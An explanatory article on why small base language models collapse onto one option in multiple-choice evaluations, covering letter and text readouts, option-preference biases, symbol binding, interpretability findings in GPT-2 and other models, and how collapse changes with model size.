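# Small base language models that give the same answer to almost every multiple-choice question

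## How a base model is made to answer a multiple-choice question

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers often test language models with multiple-choice questions from school science exams, opinion polls or personality questionnaires, because software can mark the answers. Small models tend to fail these tests by giving the same answer to nearly every question. This is called collapse or, more technically, a degenerate answer distribution. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on six sets of opinion-survey questions. The models gave the first option for every question in 13 of the 18 runs, and for at least 94.9% of the questions in the other five.

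All three were base models. A base model is trained to assign a probability to every token that might come next in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It learns this in pretraining, a long pass over text that comes mostly from the web. The task does not mark a line ending in "Answer:" as a request. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or behave as an assistant. It usually replies when someone asks it something, so evaluators can simply read the reply. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, evaluates instruction-tuned models by their written replies and base models by comparing the probabilities they assign to the candidate answers.

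The evaluator therefore constructs a base model's "answer" using a readout, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into a choice. Liu and colleagues drew the strict conclusion that their base models' outputs "cannot be interpreted as value preferences", because the models had never been trained on the required answer format. They excluded those outputs from the analysis.

### Why anyone tests small base models

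Much of the demand for testing base models comes from developers who want to check on a model before paying for all of its training. A common method is to train several small models on different candidate datasets and keep the dataset whose model scores best. Multiple-choice tests suit this purpose because tests of free writing, mathematics or coding give little signal for small base models or early in training (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024, *OLMES*).

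The test setup can change which model scores best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel et al., 2026) examined 26 models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. It scored six Norwegian ones under two setups that differed in the readout, among other things. The two resulting rankings were largely reversed, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means fully reversed ones). The dataset that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other.

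A smaller group of studies tests what a model learns from pretraining alone. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter base models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. They had mixed a billion tokens of multiple-choice material into the last stage of pretraining to make the format familiar, and they asked every question with the options in both orders. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) also trained values into models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters during pretraining, but tested the models after post-training. They still took the choices in moral dilemmas from probabilities, because a post-trained model may decline to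 choose, and they shuffled the options to guard against position effects.

### The letter readout

Gu and colleagues illustrate the format with a school science question, which in slightly shortened form gives this prompt:

```
Question: What is Earth's core mainly made of?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The evaluator feeds in the text up to and including "Answer:", and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose, to take invented figures, that "A" gets 0.12, "B" 0.09, "C" 0.05 and "D" 0.04. The remaining 0.70 lies on other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. The letter readout discards those and rescales the four letters so that they sum to one:

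$$p(\text{A}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})+P(\text{C})+P(\text{D})} = \frac{0.12}{0.30} = 0.40$$

The other letters come to 0.30, 0.17 and 0.13. A has the highest probability, so the evaluator records "basalt" and marks it wrong. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes these steps as the standard way to survey language models. Liu and colleagues used numbers instead of letters and took the option with the highest logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability. This selects the same option as taking the highest probability, because a higher logit always means a higher probability.

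Rescaling the probabilities of the four letters so that they sum to 1 never changes which letter ranks first, but it hides how much probability the model gave to other tokens. A model that puts 0.99 on the four letters and one that puts 0.01 on them can end up with identical rescaled probabilities. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that printing the options in the prompt and adding even one solved example raises the share of probability that falls on the options, but that a larger share did not always improve accuracy.

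Most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each label, so that the "B" in the list is the same token as the "B" after "Answer:". They also put five solved examples before each question, chosen to balance the correct letters, because a set with four As and one B might bias the result.

### The text readout

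The alternative is to ignore the labels and score the words. The evaluator appends "basalt" to the prompt and notes its probability, then does the same for "iron", "magma" and "quartz". An option often runs to several tokens, and the model supplies a probability for only one token at a time, so the evaluator adds up the logarithms. For an option $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ after a prompt $x$, the score is

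$$\ell(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Every term is zero or negative, so each extra token tends to drag the total down, and short options win too often. The usual remedy is to divide by length:

$$s(a) = \frac{\ell(a)}{\text{length}(a)}$$

Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.05 and another is three tokens with probability 0.3 each. Their raw scores are −3.0 and −3.6, so the short option wins. Dividing by the number of tokens changes the scores to −3.0 and −1.2, so the long option wins. Length can also be measured in characters or bytes. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* favours bytes, because two models may split the same word into different numbers of tokens. None of these divisors is neutral. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that dividing by length frequently over-corrects and favours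 long answers.

Length is not the only thing that makes some wordings likelier than others. "Bathtub" is a commoner string than "whirlpool bath" in almost any context. Part of every option's score stays the same whatever the question says, and this part is the option preference (papers call it a prior). One way to reduce it is to subtract the score that the option gets after the bare word "Answer:", with no question in front:

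$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})$$

The text readout has two versions. In the cloze version, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores each option without access to the others, so this version can't be used with options such as "none of the above". In what Qian and colleagues call the hybrid version, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator still scores their full text. The letter readout also requires symbol binding, the ability to link a letter to the text printed beside it.

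The readout can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Gu and colleagues cite two published results for the base model Llama-3 8B on the same science benchmark, each with 25 solved examples. The model got 78.6% correct with letters and 60.2% with the cloze version.

### Picking the largest probability, or sampling

Both readouts pick the option with the largest number, whereas sampling would draw an option at random in proportion to its probability. Picking the largest can turn even a slight preference for one letter into collapse. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D were 0.40, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.13 on every question, picking the largest would record A every time, while sampling would record A about 40% of the time. Picking the largest would still record A every time if A were at 0.26 and the other three were just under 0.25.

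Picked answers can thus all be the same even when the probabilities are almost flat. The percentages in Liu and colleagues' study come from picking, so the first option's lead in probability could have been narrow or overwhelming. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the full distributions when they put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, both base and post-trained. Models of a few billion parameters or fewer put especially heavy weight on A, so in these data, at least, picking did not create the preference for A.

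Evaluators still have reasons to pick the most probable option instead of sampling. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) criticised earlier personality tests that relied on sampling, because each run gave different results and some generated replies made no sense as answers. A third method is to record the probability of the correct option without choosing an answer. Accuracy scores each question 0 or 1, so a steady rise in the correct answer's probability during training doesn't change the score until that answer becomes the most probable. Among the 2-billion-parameter models of Qian and colleagues, the probability of the correct answer was more informative than the alternative measures in 93% of paired comparisons.

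### Agreement scales

Each exam question has its own options, but personality questionnaires and many polls use the same agreement scale throughout. The test that Song and colleagues used has about a thousand statements, and the model must rate how accurately each one describes it, on a five-step scale from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, so "Very Accurate" for "You love to daydream" earns 5 points for openness. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers the score, so "Very Accurate" for "You dislike changes" earns 1 point for openness. Each trait has items of both kinds.

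### Three forms of collapse

A model that repeats an answer can be choosing the same label, the same position in the list or the same wording. The tables below use invented data to show three models given the same three statements, with the options of a shortened scale arranged differently each time.

Collapse onto a letter (always A):

| Statement | Options in printed order | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
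| You love to daydream | A. Accurate, B. Neither, C. Inaccurate | A (Accurate) |
| You dislike changes | A. Inaccurate, B. Neither, C. Accurate | A (Inaccurate) |
| You worry about things | B. Neither, C. Accurate, A. Inaccurate | A (Inaccurate) |

Collapse onto a position (always the first option):

| Statement | Options in printed order | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| You love to daydream | A. Accurate, B. Neither, C. Inaccurate | A (Accurate) |
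| You dislike changes | A. Inaccurate, B. Neither, C. Accurate | A (Inaccurate) |
| You worry about things | B. Neither, C. Accurate, A. Inaccurate | B (Neither) |

Collapse onto a wording (always "Accurate"):

| Statement | Options in printed order | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| You love to daydream | A. Accurate, B. Neither, C. Inaccurate | A (Accurate) |
| You dislike changes | A. Inaccurate, B. Neither, C. Accurate | C (Accurate) |
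| You worry about things | B. Neither, C. Accurate, A. Inaccurate | C (Accurate) |

With the options in their original order, all three models produce the same answers. Reversing the option texts reveals the collapse onto a wording. Song and colleagues found real cases of this collapse in base models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using a text readout with the options listed without letters. Four of the five models they highlight chose "Very Accurate" for every statement, and still did so when the researchers reversed the list or put it in three random orders.

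Reversing the option texts doesn't show whether a model favors a letter or a position, because A still labels the first option. Shuffling the texts while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, the most common precaution in survey studies, has the same problem. Liu and colleagues' result is also ambiguous, because the first option was always numbered 1. Separating the two effects requires an unusual prompt, such as the one in the last row of each table.

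Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried two such prompts, one with the letters scrambled and one with them removed. They measured how unevenly a model's success rate varied with the letter of the correct answer. For the post-trained model gpt-3.5-turbo, on a broad knowledge test, the unevenness was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the unevenness. The results for base models were less consistent. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on two of the three tests. For these open models, removing the letters also meant switching from the letter readout to the text readout, so the comparison changes two things.

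*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes how much the scrambling test can show. When it repeated the test, the changes in bias varied too widely to rule out an effect of position. Replacing the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order did not help much, because the bias then shifted unpredictably. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a substantial bias towards A after randomising where A appeared in the list, which is evidence that the label itself has some effect. When the letters are in their usual order, A is always the first option, so a test cannot distinguish a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

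## Why one option wins almost every time

The same arithmetic applies whether a model repeats a letter, a position or a wording. Each option's score is the sum of a preference, which is the same for every question, and a content signal, which changes with the question. In a model that can do the task, the content signal is higher for the right answer. One option wins almost every time if, on almost every question, its lead in preference over each other option is larger than that option's lead in content signal.

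### The two-part score

For option $i$ and question $q$, write the score as

$$s_i(q) = b_i + c_i(q)$$

where $b_i$ is the preference and $c_i(q)$ is the content signal. The probabilities, rescaled to sum to one over the options, follow from the scores:

$$p_i(q) = \frac{e^{s_i(q)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(q)}}$$

Option A therefore beats option $j$ whenever

$$b_A - b_j > c_j(q) - c_A(q)$$

The left side is the same for every question. If it exceeds the right side for every other option on every question, the evaluator always records A, even though the content signal changes from question to question.

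Suppose a model adds 1.2 to the score for A on every question and nothing to the scores for B, C or D. The correct option gains 0.8 from its content, and each letter is correct equally often.

| Correct letter | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Probability of A | Probability of the correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
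| C | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| D | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

A has the highest score in every row, so it wins every question, even though its average probability is only about 0.51. The model in the example distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on every question, but the recorded answers don't reflect this and are right 25% of the time. Sampling from the same probabilities would give the right letter about 40% of the time. If the preference were 0.7 instead of 1.2, picking the largest probability would give the right letter every time, because 0.7 is less than 0.8.

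The switch is that abrupt only because every question in the example carries the same signal. Real questions differ, so real collapse sets in gradually. Take two options, with A ahead of B by $b$ in preference, and suppose that B's lead in content signal varies around zero from question to question, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of questions on which A wins is then

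$$\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference equal to $\sigma$ gives A 84% of the answers. Twice $\sigma$ gives it 98%, and three times $\sigma$ gives it 99.9%.

One option wins almost every time when the model's preference for it is large relative to the signal from the questions. A large preference can outweigh a substantial signal, and even a tiny preference can determine the answers if the signal is close to zero. A better way of extracting answers might recover the model's information about the questions in the first case, but there is almost nothing to recover in the second.

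The equation is the logarithm of a formula that Zheng and colleagues used for letter answers, in which the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by a belief about the text beside it. They had to assume that the prior stays the same when the option texts are reordered, and that the belief about a text does not depend on its position. Their results give some support for treating the prior as constant. The estimates hardly changed whether they used 2% or 20% of the test questions, and an estimate from one subject area worked reasonably well in others. This constancy lets their correction method, PriDe, run with little compute.

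*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that could still tell good film reviews from bad ones despite preferring one answer. The base model GPT-3 labelled reviews as Positive or Negative, and under one prompt it gave Positive a high probability for good and bad reviews alike. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labelled many bad reviews Positive. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. In the two-part score, that cut-off corresponds to a preference for Positive of about 0.75, the logarithm of 0.68/0.32.

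### Preferences that come from the prompt and from common words

Zhao and colleagues studied why the accuracy of base models varies so much with the wording of the prompt. They tested GPT-3 at 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 at 1.5 billion, mostly with a few solved examples before each test item. With GPT-3 2.7B, changing only the order of four labelled film reviews in the prompt could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They attributed this variation to three biases.

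Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most frequent answer among the solved examples. In a test of fact retrieval, with prompts such as "Obama was born in", GPT-3 2.7B repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time. The bias also explains why one solved example can be worse than none. On a task of sorting short texts into 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The researchers found that such drops occurred because the model often repeated the single example's topic.

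Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the tendency to choose the most common answer. After three positive reviews and then one negative, GPT-3 2.7B labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews Negative. In the fact-retrieval test, the model overused the answers of the first and second examples by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those of the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1.

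Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that were frequent in its pretraining text, and it can occur without any examples in the prompt. On the 14-topic task, where each topic was the correct answer equally often, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the correlation between how common a label's name is on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67, with no solved examples in the prompt. A correlation of that size means that word frequency explains less than half of the variation between labels.

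The researchers also measured a preference directly by giving GPT-3 two labeled reviews, one negative and one positive, and then "N/A" in place of the review to be judged. A model without a preference would split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. Different examples, or the same ones in another order or layout, would give a different figure, so $b_i$ depends on the prompt as well as the model. Song and colleagues later used the same idea on personality questionnaires by leaving the statement blank.

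These results all use words as labels, so applying them to letters is an inference. Majority-label bias probably applies to letters too, which is why Gu and colleagues balanced the correct letters among their solved examples. Balancing doesn't prevent recency bias, because some letter must still come last. With no solved examples, only common-token bias remains of the three, and "A" is an obvious candidate because it is also an English article.

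Frequency cannot be the whole explanation for letters either. Zheng and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama and Llama 2 families, where the training data were the same, and found no consistent pattern in the letters they favoured. If the counts of "A" and "C" in the data fixed the preference, models trained on the same data should share it. The researchers guess that the preference comes from a combination of the data, its order, model size and training settings. Models can also be biased against a letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D on a test of teaching knowledge in which each correct answer was placed in all four positions in turn. In the two-part score, this aversion is a negative $b_D$.

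### How much of the preference belongs to the letter

The letter-removal test by Zheng and colleagues included several smaller base models, whose results are the most relevant to collapse. The table gives results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, with no solved examples in the prompt. A model has one success rate for questions whose correct answer is A, another for B, and so on. Unevenness is the standard deviation of these four rates, in percentage points. A model that always answered A would have an unevenness of about 43.

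| Base model | Unevenness with letters | Unevenness without letters | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy without letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 18.5 | 5.2 | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 11.2 | 35.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8% | 44.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.2 | 12.6 | 24.7% | 30.7% |

The four most uneven models all improved a lot without letters. Llama-2-13B, the least uneven and most accurate model, got slightly worse, and the researchers suggest that a letter bias and a position bias may have partly cancelled each other out. With letters, a weak signal left Falcon-7B no more accurate than guessing and almost always wrong when the answer was D.

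These numbers don't isolate the effect of the letters, because removing them also meant switching to a text readout. With a text readout, the model has no single token to favor, so some of the drop could come from the new readout. Scrambling the letters avoids that problem, but Zheng and colleagues report that test only for gpt-3.5-turbo, where it changed little.

Replacing the letters with other symbols also made little difference in gpt-3.5-turbo. On MMLU the unevenness was 5.5 with capital letters, 6.8 with lowercase letters, 8.1 with letters in brackets and 3.8 with numbers. Five solved examples reduced the unevenness in most of the base models, for instance from 23.0 to 12.6 in Llama-2-7B, but increased it from 24.2 to 27.3 in Falcon-7B. The examples could also change which option a model favoured. Llama-30B leaned towards C when given five examples, although without examples it had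 done badly on questions whose answer was C. This fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that solved examples themselves bias a model's answers.

A model may not fully separate an option's letter from its position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examined the internal vectors at each option's letter in two post-trained models. Reassigning the letters substantially changed the arrangement of the vectors in Qwen3-8B, which suggests that alphabetical order and place in the list are entangled in that model. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the vectors mostly followed place in the list. In both models, the first option stood apart from the others. A possible reason is that a model reads from left to right, so when it reaches the first option it has no earlier option to compare it with. If a model processes the first option differently, its content signal for a text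 depends on where the text appears in the list, and the split into preference and signal is only an approximation.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review this debate in *GYROval* and conclude that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still disputed. If models differ in what they track, no single experiment could settle the direction for all of them.

### The preference for A inside GPT-2

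Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of the preference in GPT-2, a family of base models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions with two to five options and kept only questions whose correct answer was not A. The 774-million-parameter version, GPT-2 Large, answered A on 97.6% to 100% of them, depending on the set. The other three versions varied more across sets, and the largest answered A on 17.0% to 98.0% of the questions.

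One set of questions came from a task that GPT-2 can do in ordinary text. Given a sentence in which Lisa and Rachel go to the garden and Lisa gives a bone to someone, GPT-2 normally continues with "Rachel". When Li and Gao turned the same sentences into two-option questions with the wrong name as option A, GPT-2 Large answered A every time. The model could do the task, but the question format kept it from answering correctly.

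A language model keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. To predict the next token, the model takes the final token's vector after the last layer and compares it with an output direction for each token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's logit. Within the layers, attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward blocks, which papers call MLPs, work on one token's vector at a time and add a weighted mix of fixed vectors learned in training. The weights in this mix depend on the input, but the vectors are the same for every prompt.

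Li and Gao used the logit lens, a method that applies the final comparison to a single component's contribution, to see which words that component makes more likely. The push towards A came mainly from feed-forward blocks near the end of the network, such as layer 34 in GPT-2 Large and layer 20 in GPT-2 Medium. A few fixed vectors in those layers produced most of this push. One vector in GPT-2 Large contributed to the bias in all five sets of questions, and it raised "A" and "An" more than any other words.

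The other vectors in GPT-2 Small raised words such as "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It", and those in GPT-2 Medium raised "a", "an", "another" and "something". These are common ways to begin an answer in English. A model trained only to continue text may be predicting the start of a sentence after "Answer:", and the letter readout then counts the article "A" as a choice of option A. Li and Gao did not test this explanation, but it fits common-token bias and would explain why models in this family favor A so often. Another vector in GPT-2 Medium raised "first", "1" and "Firstly", which looks more like a preference for a position. Since A was always the first option in these tests, both kinds of vector would produce the same answers.

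Li and Gao also found that the last one or two layers raised the correct letter more than they raised A, but not enough to overcome the lead A had gained in earlier layers. This is consistent with the two-part score, with a content signal too weak to outweigh the preference for A. However, A was never correct in these tests, so a layer that lowered A on every question, without any information about the right answer, would have produced the same pattern.

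The bias towards A persisted, especially in the two largest versions, when the questions were made of random characters or random words. Such questions have no right answer and no content that could favour one option, so only the preference can explain the result.

To test whether the vectors they had found cause the bias, Li and Gao edited them by subtracting the output direction for A and adding eight times the output direction for the correct letter. This raised accuracy to nearly 100% in many cases. The result shows that a single vector can control the answer, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could identify the correct answer itself, because the formula for the edit already contains the correct letter. Li and Gao also tried swapping an attention head's weight on A with its weight on the correct letter. This worked for GPT-2 Medium on the sentences about names, with about 91% accuracy on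 held-out questions, but failed almost everywhere else. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks matter more than the attention heads for this bias.

### Symbol binding

The other half of the explanation is that the content signal is weak. When the answer is read from the probabilities of the letters, that signal depends on both knowledge and symbol binding, the ability to link a letter to its option's text. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this ability in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* and tested it by shuffling the options. In their opening example, the options are pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, gave the highest probability to A, pizza. When they reversed the options, it still favored A, which was now French beans.

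Their full test presents each question with its options in every possible order. A question with $n$ options has $n!$ orders, so four options give 24. For each order the researchers noted which option text won, and then calculated

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{\text{number of orders in which the most frequent winner won}}{n!}$$

PPA stands for "proportion of plurality agreement". A model that chooses the same text in every order scores 100%, whether or not the text is right. With four options, the lowest possible score is 25%. A model that always answers A gets this score because each text is labeled A in exactly a quarter of the orders. Random guessing would score roughly 35%, because over 24 orders one text usually gets chosen more often than the others by chance.

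On 100 school science questions, three models scored close to 25%: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters; CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on program code; and the smaller of two post-trained models called Instruct. Scores that low suggest that these models were repeating a letter or position rather than guessing. GPT-3 scored much higher. OpenAI had trained it further on code to make Codex and on following instructions to make the larger Instruct, and both scored about twice as high as GPT-3. Every model scored higher when the prompt included solved examples.

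PPA can detect a model that keeps choosing the same letter or position, but not one that keeps choosing the same wording. This matters for questionnaires, because a model that chooses "Very Accurate" for every statement, regardless of the order of the options, scores 100%.

Weak binding noticeably hurts performance. Robinson and colleagues compared the letter readout with text readouts on the same science questions, with five solved examples in the prompt. The text readout figures are from the best of three scoring rules.

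| Model | Kind | Letter readout | Best text readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Base | 41.4% | 57.4% |
| Instruct | Post-trained | 77.4% | 58.4% |
| Codex | Trained further on code | 83.0% | 65.6% |

GPT-3 and Instruct perform almost equally when the evaluator scores the text of the options, but they are 36 points apart when it scores the letters. GPT-3, the base model, evidently had much of the knowledge the questions required but could not express it as a letter. Both models are very large, though, and a small base model may lack some of the knowledge as well as the ability to match an answer to its letter (binding).

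### How a model that succeeds arrives at the letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests binding separately from knowledge by stating the answer in the prompt. One question reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and is followed by four colours with letters. Given three solved examples, every model produced the colour as a word every time, so any failure with letters must come from the multiple-choice format. Each question appeared with the right colour in each of the four positions in turn and with three sets of labels, so a model that always gave the same letter would score 25%.

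The models tested had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and included both base and post-trained versions. Most could do the colour task with all three sets of labels. Many that had perfect or nearly perfect scores on colours did much worse on MMLU. These models could use letters, so their errors on MMLU came from the difficulty of the questions.

To study the internal steps, the researchers chose models that do well, so most of what follows comes from post-trained models. They used activation patching. Suppose a model correctly answers A when yellow is option A and B when yellow is option B. The researchers run the A version but, at one layer, replace the final token's vector with the one from the B version. If the output changes from A to B, the inserted vector already contained the choice. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the vector before layer 24 did not change the answer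 on the colour task, but replacing it at layer 24 did. A single attention head in that layer was responsible. Later layers, mainly 26 and 29, then raised the chosen letter's score.

In this model the feed-forward blocks raised all four letters about equally. The differences between the letters came from attention heads, because only attention can bring information from the option texts, which stand earlier in the prompt, to the final token. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had any noticeable effect on the letters. In GPT-2, by contrast, Li and Gao found that feed-forward blocks did most to push the answer towards A. These results don't establish that feed-forward blocks create the preference for a letter while attention carries the information about the options, because they compare a collapsed base model with a successful post-trained one, and some attention heads in GPT-2 also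 favoured A.

A model can favour one letter in its earlier layers even when it goes on to answer correctly. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A fairly strongly at layer 20 of 28, whichever letter was right, but this preference had mostly gone by layer 22. Their paper describes the model as the base version in some places and the post-trained version in others. When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They switched to the correct labels only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. In a less capable model, this late correction might be too weak or absent, leaving the early preference as the answer.

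Wong and colleagues broke the process into smaller steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the winning option from the model's internal vectors. A probe could identify the winner at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer line, probes could identify the winner only in late layers.

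The winning option in an ordinary prompt can be identified by either its place in the list or its letter. To separate the two, the researchers reassigned the letters at random, left the texts in order, and applied the same probes without retraining them. The probes still found the place of the winning text at the line break but not its new letter, while at the answer line they found the new letter but not the place. The two models had apparently selected a text first and then retrieved its letter. Wong and colleagues report that experiments altering the models' internal vectors also supported this order.

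If small base models work in a similar way, they may fail to identify the right answer text, or they may identify it but fail to select the matching letter. Answering A every time is consistent with either failure.

### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, argue that the second kind of failure is common. They found that models often choose a wrong option even when their internal vectors encode the right one. In their account, the directions in those vectors that carry knowledge of the answer differ from the directions that determine the prediction. Aligning the two while the model was running reduced the gap between what the model encoded and what it chose on a range of multiple-choice tests.

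The gap varies between tests. Rana (2026) notes in *The Shape of Wisdom* that in Park and colleagues' results it is close to zero on knowledge tests such as MMLU and the science test ARC. Wrong answers on such tests would mostly reflect missing knowledge. Probe results can also mislead, because a classifier can sometimes extract information that the model doesn't use. Park and colleagues' intervention partly answers this objection, because it changed the models' answers.

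Rana's own results suggest that much depends on the model. He asked four post-trained models factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. When a model answered a question wrong without answer options, he asked it again with four options in four rotated orders, and counted a near miss if the model chose the right text in at least three of them. Near misses made up 60% of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

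Blind guessing would produce a near miss about 5% of the time, so the options barely helped the 1-billion-parameter model. A model that always answered A would never produce one, because it would be right in exactly one of the four orders. The smallest model may have lacked the knowledge, the binding or both, and the test doesn't show which. It answered 48% of the open questions correctly, compared with 58% to 67% for the larger three, so its knowledge was weaker but still substantial.

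### What the evidence covers for small base models

The evidence on preferences comes largely from base models. Researchers found the three biases in GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the vectors that favour A in GPT-2, and about half of the 20 models in the letter-removal tests were base models. The evidence on binding is more limited. It includes GPT-2's score in the shuffling test, GPT-3's poor results with letters, and the training checkpoints of Olmo 7B, a base model, that Wiegreffe and colleagues examined. The account in which a model chooses a text and then finds its letter comes from post-trained models that do the task well, so applying it to a collapsed base model is an extrapolation.

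The Olmo checkpoints directly show the content signal in a base model while that signal is still weak. Olmo learned the colour task fairly suddenly, between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter usually ranked first, but only by a small margin in logits, which widened substantially with much more training. On harder questions, the gaps between letters stayed small even at the end of training, including when the model answered correctly. When margins are this small, a modest preference for one letter is enough to reverse the ranking. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that small margins may be why editing a few vectors in GPT-2 changed its answers so easily.

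Symbol binding cannot explain every case. The base models that Song and colleagues tested repeated "Very Accurate" with a text readout and no letters in the prompt, so there were no letters to bind to the options. The two-part score still applies, but here the preference is for an option's wording. The signal is also harder to pick up in a questionnaire, because every item has the same options and only the statement changes. Another answer can win only if a change such as "You love to daydream" to "You dislike changes" shifts the probabilities of the five phrases enough to outweigh the model's standing preference for "Very Accurate".

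## How collapse depends on model size and training

A model's preference for an option and the signal it gets from the question can both change with model size and longer training. The census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on size, covering 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. Its base models belong to the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, MPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3 families. The others are post-trained models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4.

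### The census questions

The 25 questions cover matters such as sex, health insurance and income. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the lettered options, using normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the rescaled probability of option $i$. Equal probabilities give 1, and putting all the probability on one option gives 0. A 90/10 split between two options gives 0.47.

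With the options in the census bureau's own order, the entropy of the base models' answers rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. A given model's entropy varied little between questions, even when the entropy of human answers was high on one and low on another. For example, Americans divide almost evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "No" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past year.

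To find out why, the researchers reordered the option texts while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They used every possible order for most questions, up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models. They then averaged the probability of A over the orders and subtracted the share that an unbiased model would give it:

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

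On questions with $k$ options, A-bias ranges from $-1/k$ for a model that never answers A to $1 - 1/k$ for one that always does, which is 0.5 with two options and 0.75 with four. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, whose answers were nearly constant. Post-trained models were about as biased as base models.

The same reordering gives an average probability for each option text. In base models of every size, these averages were almost uniform on every question. This is unavoidable for the smallest models, because a model that always answers A picks each text equally often across the orders. The larger base models did not always give the same answer, so their almost uniform averages are more informative. Entropy therefore rose with size mostly because the preference for A weakened, with little sign that larger models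 responded more to the questions.

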